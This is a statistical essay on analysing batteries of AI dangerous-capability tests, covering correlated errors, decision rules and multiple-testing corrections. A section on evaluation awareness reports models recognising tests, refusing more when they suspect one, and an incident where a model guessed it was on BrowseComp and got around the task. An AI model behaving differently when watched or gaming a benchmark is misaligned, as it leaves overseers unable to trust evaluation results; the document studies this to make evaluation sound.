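*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) analyzes scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and reports that two factors explain over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that the models share. Its method uses a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict the model's other scores, with a median error of 3.9 points. This is accurate enough for a rough comparison, but it doesn't justify skipping most of the tests. Test A's observed gain is only 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a typical prediction error is larger than the sampling error of the test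 it would replace. The method also assumes that a new model follows the pattern of earlier ones, and a model with one unexpectedly dangerous skill would break that pattern.

### What makes sampling errors agree

Sampling errors become correlated when tests share something that would change if the evaluator repeated the battery. The simplest case is shared items. If two tests have n₁ and n₂ items, of which s are the same and scored the same way, and all items are independent with equal variance, the correlation is

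$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

For two tests of 200 items with 60 in common, the correlation is 0.3. The correlation of 0.5 in the running example could arise if all eight tests shared 100 items and each had another 100 of its own.

Two tests with no items in common can still be correlated if their items come from the same scenarios. Suppose each test takes five items from every simulated attack, and the score differences on any two items from one attack have a correlation of 0.3. The covariance between the two five-item averages is then 0.3 times the variance of a single item, and each average has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.44 times that of a single item. The correlation between the tests is therefore 0.3/0.44 ≈ 0.68. This is much higher than the correlation between individual items because averaging reduces the noise specific to each item but keeps what the items share.

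Evaluators often get several scores from one run of an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps. Suppose an attack begins with gaining access, which succeeds half the time, and the agent can then steal data, which succeeds half the time if it has access. Access has a pass rate of 50% and theft 25%, and no run can pass theft alone. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{0.25-0.5\times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25\times 0.1875}}=0.58.$$

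If both models have these pass rates and all runs are independent, the gains on the two scores also have a correlation of 0.58.

*ProactBench* has a milder version of this structure. Its three scores for proactive help come from the same 198 dialogues, with about three scored replies in each, and one judge model scores every reply. If a model handles a topic badly, more than one of its scores can fall. Unlike a failed break-in, which prevents the theft, a bad early reply cannot affect later ones, because the benchmark fixes the earlier turns of each dialogue in advance.

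A shared baseline also creates correlation. Suppose an evaluator compares several versions of a new model with one set of results from the old model, and every average comes from its own independent sample of the same size. Let X₁ and X₂ be the averages of two new versions, B the average of the old model, and v the variance of each. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1-B,\;X_2-B)=\mathrm{Var}(B)=v,$$

because B is the only part that the two comparisons share. Each difference has variance v + v = 2v, so the correlation is v/2v = 0.5. If the old model happened to do badly, every new version looks better than it is. With n items for each new version and n₀ for the baseline, the correlation is n/(n + n₀), so a baseline sample four times as large lowers it to 0.2.

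In the running example, the old model has a separate score on each test, so using the same old model throughout does not by itself make the results of tests A to H correlated. The correlation of 0.5 from a shared baseline applies when a single set of baseline results is used in several comparisons.

Correcting for a biased AI judge can also make test results correlated. In the earlier example with 400 items, people scored 40 of them to estimate the judge's error. The standard error was 2.4 points for that estimate and about 1.1 points for the judge's average gain on the other 360 items. If an evaluator saves effort by using the same 40 human scores to correct all eight tests, the error in that estimate enters every result, and the correlation between tests is 2.4²/(2.4² + 1.1²), or about 0.84 before rounding the standard errors. With 400 human scores, it would fall to 0.34. Reusing the scores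 also assumes that the judge is equally biased on every test. If it is not, some of the corrected results remain biased.

### Estimating the correlation matrix

An evaluator rarely has the budget to repeat a battery many times, but can use the bootstrap instead. The resampling has to keep together everything that was random together:

1. The evaluator sorts the data into independent groups. A group might be one attack scenario with all its items, every run of them, both models' scores, and a note of which tests use each score.
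2. They draw a bootstrap sample of whole groups. A group drawn twice counts twice in every test that uses it.
3. If several tests rely on the same baseline sample or the same human scores, they resample those once per round and use that one draw for all the tests.
4. They recalculate all eight gains, standard errors and test statistics.
5. After, say, 10,000 rounds, they have a table with eight columns, and the correlations between the columns form the estimated matrix.

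For plain averages, a formula gives nearly the same answer without any resampling. Let D_cj be the sum, over the items of test j in group c, of each item's score difference minus the test's average difference. It is zero if the test uses nothing from the group. The estimated correlation between tests j and k is

$$\hat r_{jk}=\frac{\sum_c D_{cj}D_{ck}}{\sqrt{\sum_c D_{cj}^2\,\sum_c D_{ck}^2}}.$$

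The sums under the square root are the ones in the clustered standard error. Only groups that both tests use contribute to the sum in the numerator, so tests with no groups in common have an estimated correlation of zero.

If the evaluator resamples each test separately, one shared item may appear three times in test A's sample and not at all in test B's, so the estimated correlation will be close to zero whatever the true correlation is. How much this matters depends on the decision rule. An evaluator who corrects for the largest of eight results will merely set too strict a threshold. If the true correlation is 0.5, an evaluator who averages the eight gains will understate the standard error by a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 2.1, and a test at the 5% level will then give a false positive 22% of the time.

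The opposite mistake is to link unrelated items. Some programs draw a single list of item numbers and apply it to every test, so item 17 of A always comes with item 17 of B. If both tests list their items from easy to hard, this produces a correlation between unrelated tests.

With few groups, the correlation estimates are poor even when the resampling is done correctly. An estimated correlation of 0.5 from 40 scenarios has an approximate 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.70, and more rounds of resampling do not narrow it. Eight tests have 28 pairs, so some of the estimates will probably be far off. With eight or fewer groups, the estimated correlation matrix for those tests always implies that some weighted combination of them has no random error, which is absurd. Pass-or-fail scores also make estimation harder, because two models often get the same result on an item. In test A the two models differ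 on 43 of 200 items, so if another test shared 20 of the 200, the models would probably differ on only about four of those.

An evaluator in this position can average the estimates from similar pairs, or repeat the analysis with a low and a high correlation, such as 0.2 and 0.7. The repeated analysis needs both values because a low correlation is worse when any one rejection is enough, and a high correlation is worse when the results are averaged.

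### Bias that all the tests share

With correlated noise, errors in the results of one battery tend to occur together but average out to zero over many repetitions, whereas a shared bias shifts the results in every repetition. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, citing earlier work, write that scores can change by 1 to 3 points between identical runs and by more than 5 points between versions of the testing software. The changes between identical runs are noise, but the software effect becomes a shared bias if the evaluator tests the new model with a new version and compares it with the old model's archived scores.

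Suppose this gives the new model a spurious 5 points on all eight tests, and each test has the same standard error as test A, 3.2 points. At the corrected threshold of 0.00625, each test then rejects a true null hypothesis 17% of the time. If the sampling errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 78%, when the correction is supposed to keep it at or below 5%. As with a biased judge, adding items would raise the false positive rate. Knowing the correlation matrix exactly would not help, because it describes how the results vary around their averages, and the bias shifts the averages.

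A model that recognises a test may produce this kind of bias, and the evaluator can't remove it by using the same software for both models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. The models were shown 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, such as chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, for example whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can fail on another.

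They report the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, where guessing would give 0.5. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model had the highest value, although the Claude models also differ in size. This makes comparisons between a model and its predecessor less reliable, because a reaction to being tested cancels only if both models react equally, and the newer one is probably better at recognising the test.

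Li and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measurement. They asked the models directly, so the results are closer to an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, and a model could have answered dishonestly. The public transcripts of real use may also differ from a developer's actual traffic. Most importantly, a model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

The evidence on how test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse more often when their written reasoning mentions a possible test. A refusal usually counts as a failure in a dangerous-capability test, so these refusals would hide a real gain in capability. Test awareness can also raise scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and got around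 the task that the test was meant to measure.

However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which such reasoning had little causal effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. When Anthropic tried suppressing Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognition, it found a modest increase in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful requests, and limited effects elsewhere (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reports "only modest behavioral effects".

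Even a modest effect can matter when the gain being assessed is only a few points, and the effect may differ between tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring recognition and its effects in open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Some of the other 14 may be real but too small for the study to detect. Still, an evaluator can't count on correcting the other seven tests by subtracting the shift measured on one.

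An evaluator can allow for a bias of a stated size. If recognition might have inflated test A by up to 3 points, they can test whether the gain exceeds 3 points instead of zero. The test statistic falls from 2.63 to (8.5 − 3)/3.23 = 1.70, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.044, which is still below 0.05 but well above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. If recognition might have lowered the score, the evaluator has to add the same allowance to the estimated gain before ruling out a dangerous one. The 3-point figure has to come from an experiment that changes how recognisable the test is and measures the scores again, because a recognition rate like those in *EvalDetectBench* does not convert into points.

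## Decision rules based on any test, every test, a count or an average

Correlation between tests makes a false conclusion less likely under some decision rules and more likely under others. A decision rule specifies which conclusion follows from each combination of results, for example "restrict the model's release if at least one of the eight tests rejects its null hypothesis". In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe the rules Spotify uses to decide whether to release a product change. They point out that every correction for multiple tests implies a decision rule, and that the correction is usually wrong if the company decides by a different rule. An evaluator therefore has to choose the claim first, then the decision rule, then the correction.

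### Any test

Under the any-test rule, the evaluator concludes "the new model is more capable at something" if at least one test is significant. This conclusion is false only when all eight null hypotheses are true. When they are, and each test uses a 0.05 significance level, the chance of a false conclusion is 34% for independent tests, 22% at a correlation of 0.5 and 14% at 0.8. The chance falls as correlation rises because false positives tend to occur together, so fewer batteries contain any.

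The simplest correction uses a threshold of 0.00625 for each test, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, however correlated the tests are. Test A's p-value of 0.004 is below that threshold, so the example does support "more capable at something". The rule also needs no extra allowance for power. Schultzberg and colleagues show that if each test has 80% power at its corrected threshold, the rule as a whole has at least 80% power, because one detection is enough.

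### The dispute over correcting at all

Some researchers think routine correction is a mistake. The best-known objection is by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, and *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls it the clearest. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman points out that a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a given true null hypothesis 5% of the time, however many tests the researcher runs. A stricter threshold lowers that rate only by missing more real effects. In the example, a test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has only 50% power at 0.00625. Rothman also argues that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the default explanation for everything, and that this contradicts the premise of empirical research that nature follows regular laws.

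The point about power is correct and important. The point about the universal null hypothesis is weaker, because a correction with strong control controls the error rate whichever null hypotheses are true. Frane replies in this way to a related complaint, which compares correction to telling a doctor who ordered 20 laboratory tests only that some results are abnormal. That would describe a single overall test, but a correction with strong control lets the researcher say which results are abnormal.

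The psychologist Mark Rubin makes the objection more precise in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) by separating a claim about one hypothesis from a claim that needs at least one rejection among several. If a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and concludes only that there is a difference for biology, one test supports that claim and its error rate is 5%. In Rubin's view, this holds even if the researcher makes millions of such claims. Only the claim that there is a difference in at least one of the three subjects needs a correction, and a researcher who corrects without making that claim loses power unnecessarily.

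Rubin and the defenders of correction agree on the arithmetic. If the new model is no better at anything, each of the eight tests has a 5% chance of producing a false claim, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 34%. They disagree about whether the 34% matters to someone who makes only separate claims. For a battery, this depends on what the developer does with the results. If the developer delays the release when any test rejects, the decision follows the any-test rule and, by Rubin's own argument, needs a correction, even if the evaluator reports each result separately. If each test controls only its own safeguard, so that a gain on A affects only the safeguard for A's tasks, the case for leaving the tests uncorrected is much stronger.

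The argument is harder to accept when evaluators choose which results to report. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, considers a researcher who runs 20 tests and reports the only significant one. Philosophers of statistics such as Deborah Mayo assign this procedure an error rate of up to 64%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests rejects when there are no real effects. Rubin replies that the 64% applies to a joint hypothesis the researcher never mentioned, so the rate for the reported hypothesis is still 5%, though he accepts that leaving out the null results can mislead in other ways. But if there are no real effects, someone who reads only the reported result will see a false finding after 64% of such searches. Outsiders usually see the safety results that a developer has chosen to publish, so Mayo's number is probably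 more useful to them.

Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that dividing the significance level by the number of tests makes sense only where real effects are rare and false positives do vastly more harm than false negatives to everyone affected. They also consider it unwise to skip formal correction when testing several related hypotheses, since the relations between them can make the results more accurate. Most importantly, they separate reporting evidence from deciding what to do about it. An evaluator can report eight estimates with their uncertainty and leave the reader to judge, but a decision always involves a judgment about the harm errors would do, even if nobody has written it down.

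### Building in the cost of a missed danger

For dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may well be worse than a false alarm, which would argue against a strict correction. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for studies of how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm. They recommend lenient corrections, reporting both raw and corrected p-values, and at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers much the same kind of study, instead sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. With the same sample, a one-sided test that has 95% power at 0.05 has only 76% power at 0.005, so it would miss the smallest effect that matters about one time in four.

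Vaccaro and colleagues are probably right about the harm from wrong decisions, but it is better to account for that harm when choosing the significance level, the power and the null hypothesis. Calling a rule "lenient" does not specify its error rate, and an evaluator who reports two p-values still has to choose which one to base the decision on.

The level is the easiest to change. An evaluator who can tolerate more false alarms could accept a family-wise error rate of 20% and test each of A to H at 0.20/8 = 0.025. Tests A to D would then reject instead of A alone, and everyone would know how often to expect a false alarm.

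The evaluator can choose the significance level by comparing expected losses. Suppose that a single test has 80% power at 0.05 against a dangerous gain, that one new model in five has such a gain and the rest have none, and that missing it is as bad as ten false alarms. At 0.05, the expected loss per model, measured in false alarms, is 0.8 × 0.05 for false alarms plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 for missed dangers, or 0.44. A level of about 0.19 minimizes the expected loss, at 0.26, and gives the test 95% power. If only one model in twenty had the dangerous gain, the best level would be about 0.07, so the choice depends heavily on a guess about how common dangerous models are.

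In *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, Aisbett (2024) also finds that the optimal alpha level is sensitive to quantities researchers have to estimate. She proposes testing the same hypothesis at several levels and linking each level to a different decision. For example, a developer might run further tests if p is at most 0.20 and add safeguards if it is at most 0.01.

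Power depends mainly on the number of items. Of these changes, only running more items reduces missed dangers without causing more false alarms.

The choice of null hypothesis matters most, because it determines what happens when the evidence is weak. If the null hypothesis is "no more capable", a battery with too few items will usually show no significant increase, and the release will go ahead. If it is "the danger exceeds the limit", the same battery will usually fail to show that the model is safe, and the release will wait. Under the second null hypothesis, the 5% significance level limits the chance of approving a dangerous model instead of the chance of a false alarm.

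### Every test

For each test, the evaluator now sets a limit, the largest gain in dangerous capability the developer will accept. The null hypothesis of test j is that the true gain is at or above its limit. Under the every-test rule, the evaluator calls the model acceptable only if all eight tests reject their null hypotheses. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the overall null hypothesis is that at least one of the eight null hypotheses is true.

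The rule needs no correction. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a technical report that he later published as a 1982 journal article, gives a short proof. Let R_j be the event that test j rejects at level 0.05, and suppose that the model is at or above the limit on at least one test, k. Then

$$P(R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_8) \le P(R_k) \le 0.05.$$

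The first inequality holds because all eight tests can reject only if test k does. The second holds because test k is valid and its null hypothesis is true. The proof does not use the correlation between the tests, and the evaluator does not need to know which test is k.

Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colour and fire resistance. Some of the measurements are continuous, others are pass-or-fail, and some are likely to be correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to specify. The every-test rule doesn't require such a model, only a valid test for each standard.

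The chance of a false approval is often far below 5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which two independent tests with true null hypotheses both reject with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. If the new model were exactly at the limit on all eight tests, the chance of a false approval would be almost zero with independent tests and about 0.05% at a correlation of 0.5. Rubin mentions a proposal to use this gap to raise the significance level of each test, which would recover some power.

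Raising the level would break the guarantee, though. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit on one test and so far below it on the other seven that those always reject. Approval then depends only on the first test, and a false approval happens exactly 5% of the time. Berger proves that the false approval rate reaches the full level in this worst case under mild conditions. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves the corresponding results for tests at different levels, where the false approval rate of the whole rule is at most the highest of those levels. A model with one dangerous skill and seven harmless results is also realistic, and probably the case evaluators should worry about most.

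The drawback of the rule is that it can reject safe models. If a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, it passes all eight with probability 0.9⁸ = 43% when the tests are independent. This rises to 63% at a correlation of 0.5 and 76% at 0.8, because failures tend to occur together. The correlation does not affect the 5% guarantee.

To be sure of approving a safe model at least 80% of the time, the evaluator has to correct the power of the tests instead of their level, as Schultzberg and colleagues explain. Dividing the tolerable 20% failure rate among eight tests allows each a 2.5% chance of failing a safe model, so each test needs 97.5% power. Raising the power from 80% to 97.5% takes about 2.1 times as many items in every test.

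*Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) presents tests for normal data that have the same error limit as a standard test and more power everywhere. However, Berger's report cites a result by Erich Lehmann that, under certain conditions, the simple rule is the most powerful of all rules in which a better result can never turn a pass into a fail. Any more powerful rule must then sometimes reject a model because one of its results was safer, which would be very hard to defend to a developer or a regulator.

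The same proof applies when an evaluator has several analyses of one question and does not know which to trust. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) shows that if at least one of the planned analyses is valid, requiring all of them to reject keeps the error rate at the stated level. For example, an evaluator who is unsure whether to treat test items as separate or as groups can run both analyses and require both p-values to be at most 0.05. This keeps the error rate at or below 5% if either analysis is valid and both test the same null hypothesis.

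A decision can also combine rules. At Spotify, a product change has to improve at least one success measure, such as minutes of music played, without seriously harming any guardrail measure, such as minutes of podcasts played. Only the success measures need a stricter significance level. A developer could judge a model update the same way, with an any-test rule for usefulness and an every-test rule for safety.

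Another option is to base the decision on a single analysis. The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, for a study of brain-oxygen monitoring in extremely preterm infants, names one primary analysis and uses the others only to discuss the result. It does this because requiring any one of several analyses to succeed needs a correction, and requiring all of them to succeed loses power. This approach works well for several analyses of one outcome but less well for eight different dangerous skills, because the evaluator would have to ignore seven of them.

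### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

A test that does not reject its null hypothesis supports no claim. Tests F, G and H did not reject "no more capable", so a developer cannot use those results to report that the model is safe on those three. Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that to claim a negligible effect, the researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then test whether the true effect is smaller.

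A non-inferiority test does this in one direction. In medicine, it shows that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin Δ. For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator has to show that the new model does not exceed its predecessor by Δ or more. With an average gain of d̄ and a standard error SE, the test statistic is

$$T = \frac{\bar d - \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

and a sufficiently negative value rejects the null hypothesis that the true gain is Δ or more. At the 5% level, this happens when T is −1.645 or lower, or equivalently when d̄ + 1.645 × SE is at or below Δ.

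Suppose that the limit is 5 percentage points and that all eight tests have test A's standard error of 3.23 points. The p-values of F, G and H then correspond to the following gains:

| Test | Observed gain | p-value for "no more capable" | p-value for "gain of 5 points or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3.8 points | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| G | 0.7 points | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| H | −1.7 points | 0.70 | 0.02 |

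Only H shows that the gain is below the limit. F and G show neither a gain nor its absence, and would need more items to do so. The model fails the every-test rule, since A to E have larger observed gains and cannot pass either.

The example also shows how hard it is to reject the reversed null hypothesis. With 200 items per test, a model with no gain would pass a given test 46% of the time. Raising this to 90% would require about 715 items per test, and 97.5% would require about 1,085. Before running the battery, an evaluator should calculate these pass rates and item counts for the limits that the developer cares about. If the evaluator can't get enough items, the honest options are to set a higher limit or make no claim of safety.

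Researchers use an equivalence test to show that a difference is small in both directions. A developer might use one to argue that a compressed version of a model performs like the original, so the original's safety results still apply. The usual method is the smallest case of the every-test rule. It consists of two one-sided tests, with the null hypotheses "the difference is Δ or more" and "the difference is −Δ or less", and the researcher claims equivalence only if both tests reject. Hemerik explains that no correction for multiple testing is necessary because the difference cannot satisfy both null hypotheses at once.

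Equivalence tests can be impossible to pass. With a standard error of 3.23 points, each of the two one-sided tests rejects only if the observed difference is at least 5.3 points inside its limit. If the limits are 5 points above and below zero, no observed difference can meet both conditions, not even zero.

### A count of significant tests

An evaluator might consider one rejection too little evidence and eight too many to require, and so conclude "more capable" if at least three of the eight tests reject at 0.05. If no capability has improved and the tests are independent, this happens only 0.6% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 the rate is 4.6%, almost eight times as high, and at 0.8 it is 5.9%. The rate rises because, when tests are correlated, a single unlucky sample can produce false positives on several of them.

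An evaluator who assumed independence would therefore think this rule much stricter than it is. Without any assumption about the correlation, the only simple limit on the rule's false positive rate is 13%, because the expected number of false positives per battery is 0.4, so at most 0.4/3 of batteries can have three or more.

These rates apply to the claim "more capable at something". The claim that the model has improved on at least three tests, which an evaluator might make after seeing the five rejections in the example, has a different null hypothesis. Suppose the model has made large gains on exactly two tests, which always reject. One false positive among the other six is then enough for a false conclusion, and the chance of at least one is 26% for independent tests and 19% at a correlation of 0.5.

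A valid rule for "at least three" has to allow for this case. If at most two null hypotheses are false, at least six are true. Requiring the third-smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083 therefore keeps the error rate at or below 5%, whatever the correlation. In the example, the third-smallest is 0.012, so the evaluator cannot make the claim. For "at least two", the same reasoning requires the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7 = 0.0071, which test B's 0.007 only just meets.

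### An average of the results

Averages are the most sensitive to correlation. Suppose the evaluator adds up the eight test statistics and divides by their standard deviation. For independent tests, the standard deviation of the sum is √8 = 2.8. At a correlation ρ between every pair it is

$$\sqrt{8\,(1+7\rho)},$$

which is 6 when ρ is 0.5. An evaluator who uses 2.8 anyway will get a false positive 22% of the time instead of 5%, as with the understated standard error of an average gain. At a correlation of 0.8 the rate is 26%. Averaging reduces noise by letting independent errors cancel, and correlated errors cancel much less.

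In the example, the test statistics add up to 12.1. Dividing by 2.8 gives a p-value of about 0.00001, and dividing by 6 gives 0.022. The second p-value is correct if the correlation is 0.5, and it still supports a gain on average. But the evaluator has to know the correlation at least roughly to use this rule, which isn't necessary for the every-test rule or the simplest correction for the any-test rule.

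Even with the right standard deviation, an average can hide the most important result. Suppose the new model has gained five standard errors on A and nothing on the other tests. At a correlation of 0.5, the average rule detects this only 21% of the time, while the any-test rule with a threshold of 0.00625 detects it more than 99% of the time. If the model has instead gained one standard error on every test, the average rule detects the improvement 38% of the time and the any-test rule 27%. An average is therefore suitable for a claim about general improvement, but it is a poor way to detect a gain in a single dangerous skill, because losses on harmless tasks can offset that gain.

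### Combined p-values

Instead of averaging test statistics, an evaluator can combine the p-values into one. The null hypothesis is again that the new model is no more capable on any of the eight tests. Fisher's method, the best known, uses

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{8} \ln p_i.$$

If a null hypothesis is true and its p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of eight independent values of this kind follows a chi-squared distribution with 16 degrees of freedom. In the example, the sum T is 51.0, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.000016.

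Hemerik warns that Fisher's method tends to give too many false positives when p-values are positively related. At a correlation of 0.5, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 16%. Brown's 1975 adjustment corrects for this by using a scaled chi-squared distribution with the right mean and variance. The mean of T is still 16, but for jointly normal statistics with a correlation of 0.5, each pair adds a covariance of about 1.81, which raises the variance from 32 to 32 + 2 × 28 × 1.81 ≈ 133. The evaluator divides T by 133/32 ≈ 4.2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with about 3.8 degrees of freedom. The combined p-value becomes 0.014, nearly a thousand times the unadjusted value.

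Two newer methods do not need the correlation as an input. The Cauchy combination turns each p-value into a number that follows a standard Cauchy distribution if the null hypothesis is true, and averages them:

$$C = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \tan\!\big(\pi(\tfrac12 - p_i)\big), \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{\arctan C}{\pi}.$$

The average of independent copies of a Cauchy variable has the same distribution as a single copy. The average of identical copies does too, so the method is exact at correlations of 0 and 1. In between, it is approximate. The approximation works for small combined p-values when every pair of test statistics is jointly normal, but it is less reliable around 0.05. In the example, C is 22.3 and p is 0.014.

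The Cauchy combination has a serious weakness with one-sided tests. If the new model is clearly worse on one test, that test's p-value is near 1, which the method converts to a huge negative number that can cancel out the gains on all the other tests. For example, if test H's p-value were 0.999 instead of 0.70, the combined p-value would rise from 0.014 to 0.98.

The harmonic mean avoids this problem. It is 8 divided by the sum of 1/p_i, and in the example it is again 0.014. The smallest p-values dominate it, and test A alone contributes 44% of the sum. The harmonic mean is not a valid p-value, though it is close to one when it is small and the tests are independent. To make it valid at any correlation, the evaluator has to multiply it by about 4.25 for eight tests, which gives 0.060 and no rejection. The simplest correction for the any-test rule is also valid at any correlation and gives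 8 × 0.004 = 0.032, so the harmonic mean is not an improvement here. Averages of e-values, another measure of evidence, are also valid at any correlation.

None of these combined p-values shows which capability has improved. A value of 0.014 may come from a large gain on A, small gains on every test, or anything in between. The evaluator can claim that the new model improved on at least one capability, but has to correct the individual tests' p-values for multiple testing before claiming a gain on A.

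The table gives the error rates for the running example, with each test at the 0.05 level. Except in the two rows for the every-test rule, no capability has improved. The worst case is a model exactly at the limit on one test and far below it on the others. A "safe" model is one that passes each test with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Outcome | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
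| Any test, uncorrected | False alarm | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| Every test, reversed null hypotheses | Approval of a dangerous model, worst case | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Every test, reversed null hypotheses | Approval of a safe model | 43% | 63% | 76% |
| At least three of eight | False alarm | 0.6% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Average, treated as independent | False alarm | 5% | 22% | 26% |
| Fisher's method, treated as independent | False alarm | 5% | about 16% | about 18% |

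## Corrections that hold whatever the correlation

An evaluator who wants to name the capabilities that improved has to judge A to H one by one and still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Several methods do this without requiring any knowledge of how the tests are correlated. Others look almost the same but work only if the tests are related in a particular way.

### Bonferroni's correction

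Bonferroni's correction is the simple one from earlier sections, which rejects each null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m, or 0.00625 in the example. The proof needs only the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If N is the set of tests whose null hypotheses are true and m₀ is their number, then

$$P(\text{any false positive})=P\Big(\bigcup_{i\in N}\{P_i\le \alpha/m\}\Big)\le\sum_{i\in N}P(P_i\le \alpha/m)\le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m}\le\alpha.$$

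The union bound holds however much the events overlap, so the proof requires no assumption about correlation. N, the set of true null hypotheses, can be any subset of the tests, so the correction controls the family-wise error rate in the strong sense.

The actual error rate is often lower than 5%. If only three of the eight null hypotheses are true, the bound is 3 × 0.00625 = 1.9%. If all eight are true, the rate is 4.9% for independent tests and about 3.8% at a correlation of 0.5. Raising the threshold for all eight tests still requires knowing something about their dependence, because if no two tests ever gave a false positive together, the eight chances of 0.625% would add up to exactly 5%. Max-statistic methods, covered in the next section, get a higher threshold by estimating the correlation.

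Bonferroni's correction also provides confidence limits. For test A, with a gain of 8.5 points and a standard error of 3.23, the corrected lower limit is 8.5 − 2.50 × 3.23 = 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points without correction. If the evaluator calculates all eight limits this way, there is at least a 95% chance that all are correct. Hemerik notes that most other corrections have no matching intervals, which is a disadvantage when the size of a gain matters.

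The tests don't need equal shares of the 0.05. If test i rejects at w_i × 0.05 and the weights w_i add up to 1, the same proof applies. Suppose the evaluator considers D's tasks the most dangerous and gives D half the level, 0.025, which leaves 0.0036 for each of the other seven. D's p-value of 0.021 is now low enough, but A's 0.004 no longer is. The evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise they could give the whole 0.05 to the test with the smallest p-value, which for eight independent tests would raise the chance of a false rejection back to 34%.

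The bound also works for groups of tests. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *BOOST*, divide a large family of tests into blocks of three. They prove that if each block controls its own error rate and the blocks' levels add up to 0.05, the overall error rate is at most 5%, even when the blocks are correlated. Their rule for testing within a block relies mainly on independence, which is hard to defend for tests that share items.

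### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure, published in 1979, rejects everything that Bonferroni's correction rejects and sometimes more, under the same conditions:

1. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. They compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, they stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise they reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
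4. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and reject nothing further, even if a later p-value is below its own threshold.

In the example, A's 0.004 is below 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and B's 0.007 is just below 0.05/7 = 0.00714. C's 0.012 is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so the evaluator stops with two rejections.

The thresholds can rise after A's null hypothesis is rejected. If that hypothesis was true, the evaluator has already made a false positive, and the family-wise error rate doesn't count further ones. If it was false, at most seven true null hypotheses remain, so the correction only has to cover seven.

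### Closed testing

Closed testing makes this argument exact and gives a general way to build corrections. For every combination of null hypotheses, the evaluator tests the claim that all of them are true at level 0.05. The evaluator rejects an individual null hypothesis only if they reject every combination that contains it.

Suppose a battery consisted only of tests B, D and F, with p-values of 0.007, 0.021 and 0.12. There are seven combinations. The evaluator can test each with Bonferroni's correction, comparing its smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of members:

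| Combination | Smallest p-value | Threshold | Reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D and F | 0.007 | 0.0167 | yes |
| B and D | 0.007 | 0.025 | yes |
| B and F | 0.007 | 0.025 | yes |
| D and F | 0.021 | 0.025 | yes |
| B | 0.007 | 0.05 | yes |
| D | 0.021 | 0.05 | yes |
| F | 0.12 | 0.05 | no |

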